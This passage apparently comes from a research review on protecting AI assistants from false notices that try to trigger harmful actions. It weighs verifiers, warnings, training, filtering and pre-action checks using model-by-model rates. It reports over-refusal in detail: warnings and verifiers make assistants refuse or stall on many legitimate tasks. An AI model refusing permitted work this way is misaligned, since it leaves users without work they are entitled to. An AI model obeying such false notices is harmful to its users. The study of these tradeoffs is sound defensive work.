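Any assistant with a verifier needs something useful to do when an action is blocked, such as asking the user or looking for an official source. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah (2026) tested two fairly small models as simulated airline and shop assistants. Verifier checks intercepted up to 94% of actions that broke the rules, but in most settings the assistants completed fewer than 5% of tasks safely. After a block, they recovered at most 21% of the time, and almost never in complex shop tasks.

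### The cost of caution

With the warning, Gemini 3.6 Flash's rate of harmful execution fell from 29% to 7%, but its rate of legitimate execution also fell, from 89% to 48%. Most notices that an assistant receives are probably genuine, so the drop in harmful execution alone overstates the warning's benefit.

Suppose Gemini receives 1,000 notices, of which 50 are false. The warning prevents 50 × (0.29 − 0.07) = 11 harmful actions, but it also stops 950 × (0.89 − 0.48) ≈ 390 legitimate tasks. The warning is therefore worthwhile only if a harmful action is more than 35 times as bad as a lost task. If the two were equally bad, more than about 65% of the notices would have to be false for the warning to be worthwhile.

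The same calculation gives the following estimates for the other remedies. The rows for training use the real attacks and the rating question, so they are only roughly comparable with the others.

| Remedy and model | Harmful actions avoided | Legitimate tasks lost | Tasks lost per harmful action avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning, Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11 | 390 | 35 |
| Warning, Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 171 | 16 |
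| Warning, Gemma 2 9B | 2 | 19 | 10 |
| Warning, Gemma 2 27B | 10 | 67 | 7 |
| Training, Gemma 2 9B | 36 | 129 | 4 |
| Training, Llama 3.1 8B | 25 | 9 | 0.3 |

Gemini's tradeoff is even harder to justify. It had already refused every false request for payments or credentials, so all 11 prevented actions would concern schedules, places and procedures, where mistakes are often easier to correct.

Recent proprietary models can also be very safe but fail many harmless tasks. In the spa-booking study, Claude Opus 5.5 at low effort completed none of the harmful tasks and 78% of the harmless ones. GPT-6.1 Sol at low effort completed 3.6% of the harmful tasks and 84% of the harmless ones. At high effort, it completed only 0.2% of the harmful tasks but just 24% of the harmless ones, mostly because it ran out of steps. A test that counted only harmful actions would rank GPT-6.1 Sol higher at high effort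 than at low effort, where it was far more useful.

Asking the user does less harm than refusing outright. But if Gemini, when given the warning, asked about every notice it declined to act on, it would ask about 494 genuine notices and 47 false ones. About one question in twelve would concern a false notice, and a user used to approving genuine requests may approve a false one without reading it.

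### Matching the remedy to the setting

Filtering suits an assistant that answers questions from a collection whose sources the developer knows, such as a company's own documents. On the open web, filtering needs a minimum standard as well as a ranking, and the assistant must be free to say that it found nothing reliable. Filtering does little for someone who forwards a false notice and asks the assistant to act on it, because the notice arrives with the request.

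A check just before the action is the best choice for payments, passwords and other actions that are hard to reverse. Fixed code can compare the details with the user's records, and a separate model can review cases the code cannot resolve. The assistant should ask the user only about actions that fail one of these checks, so that questions stay rare enough for people to take them seriously.

Actions that are easy to undo need less protection. If a notice reports that a class has moved, the assistant could add the new time to the calendar, mark it as unconfirmed and keep the old entry. Under Kanaan and colleagues' scoring, this would count as harmful execution, yet it may serve the user better than a refusal.

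Training makes sense for a developer who controls the model's weights and knows which tools it will have. A developer who can change only the prompt should try a warning first, because it takes almost no effort to write. But the warning's effect ranged from 2 percentage points on Qwen3 to 22 on Gemini, so the developer has to test it on the model they are using, with genuine requests as well as false ones.
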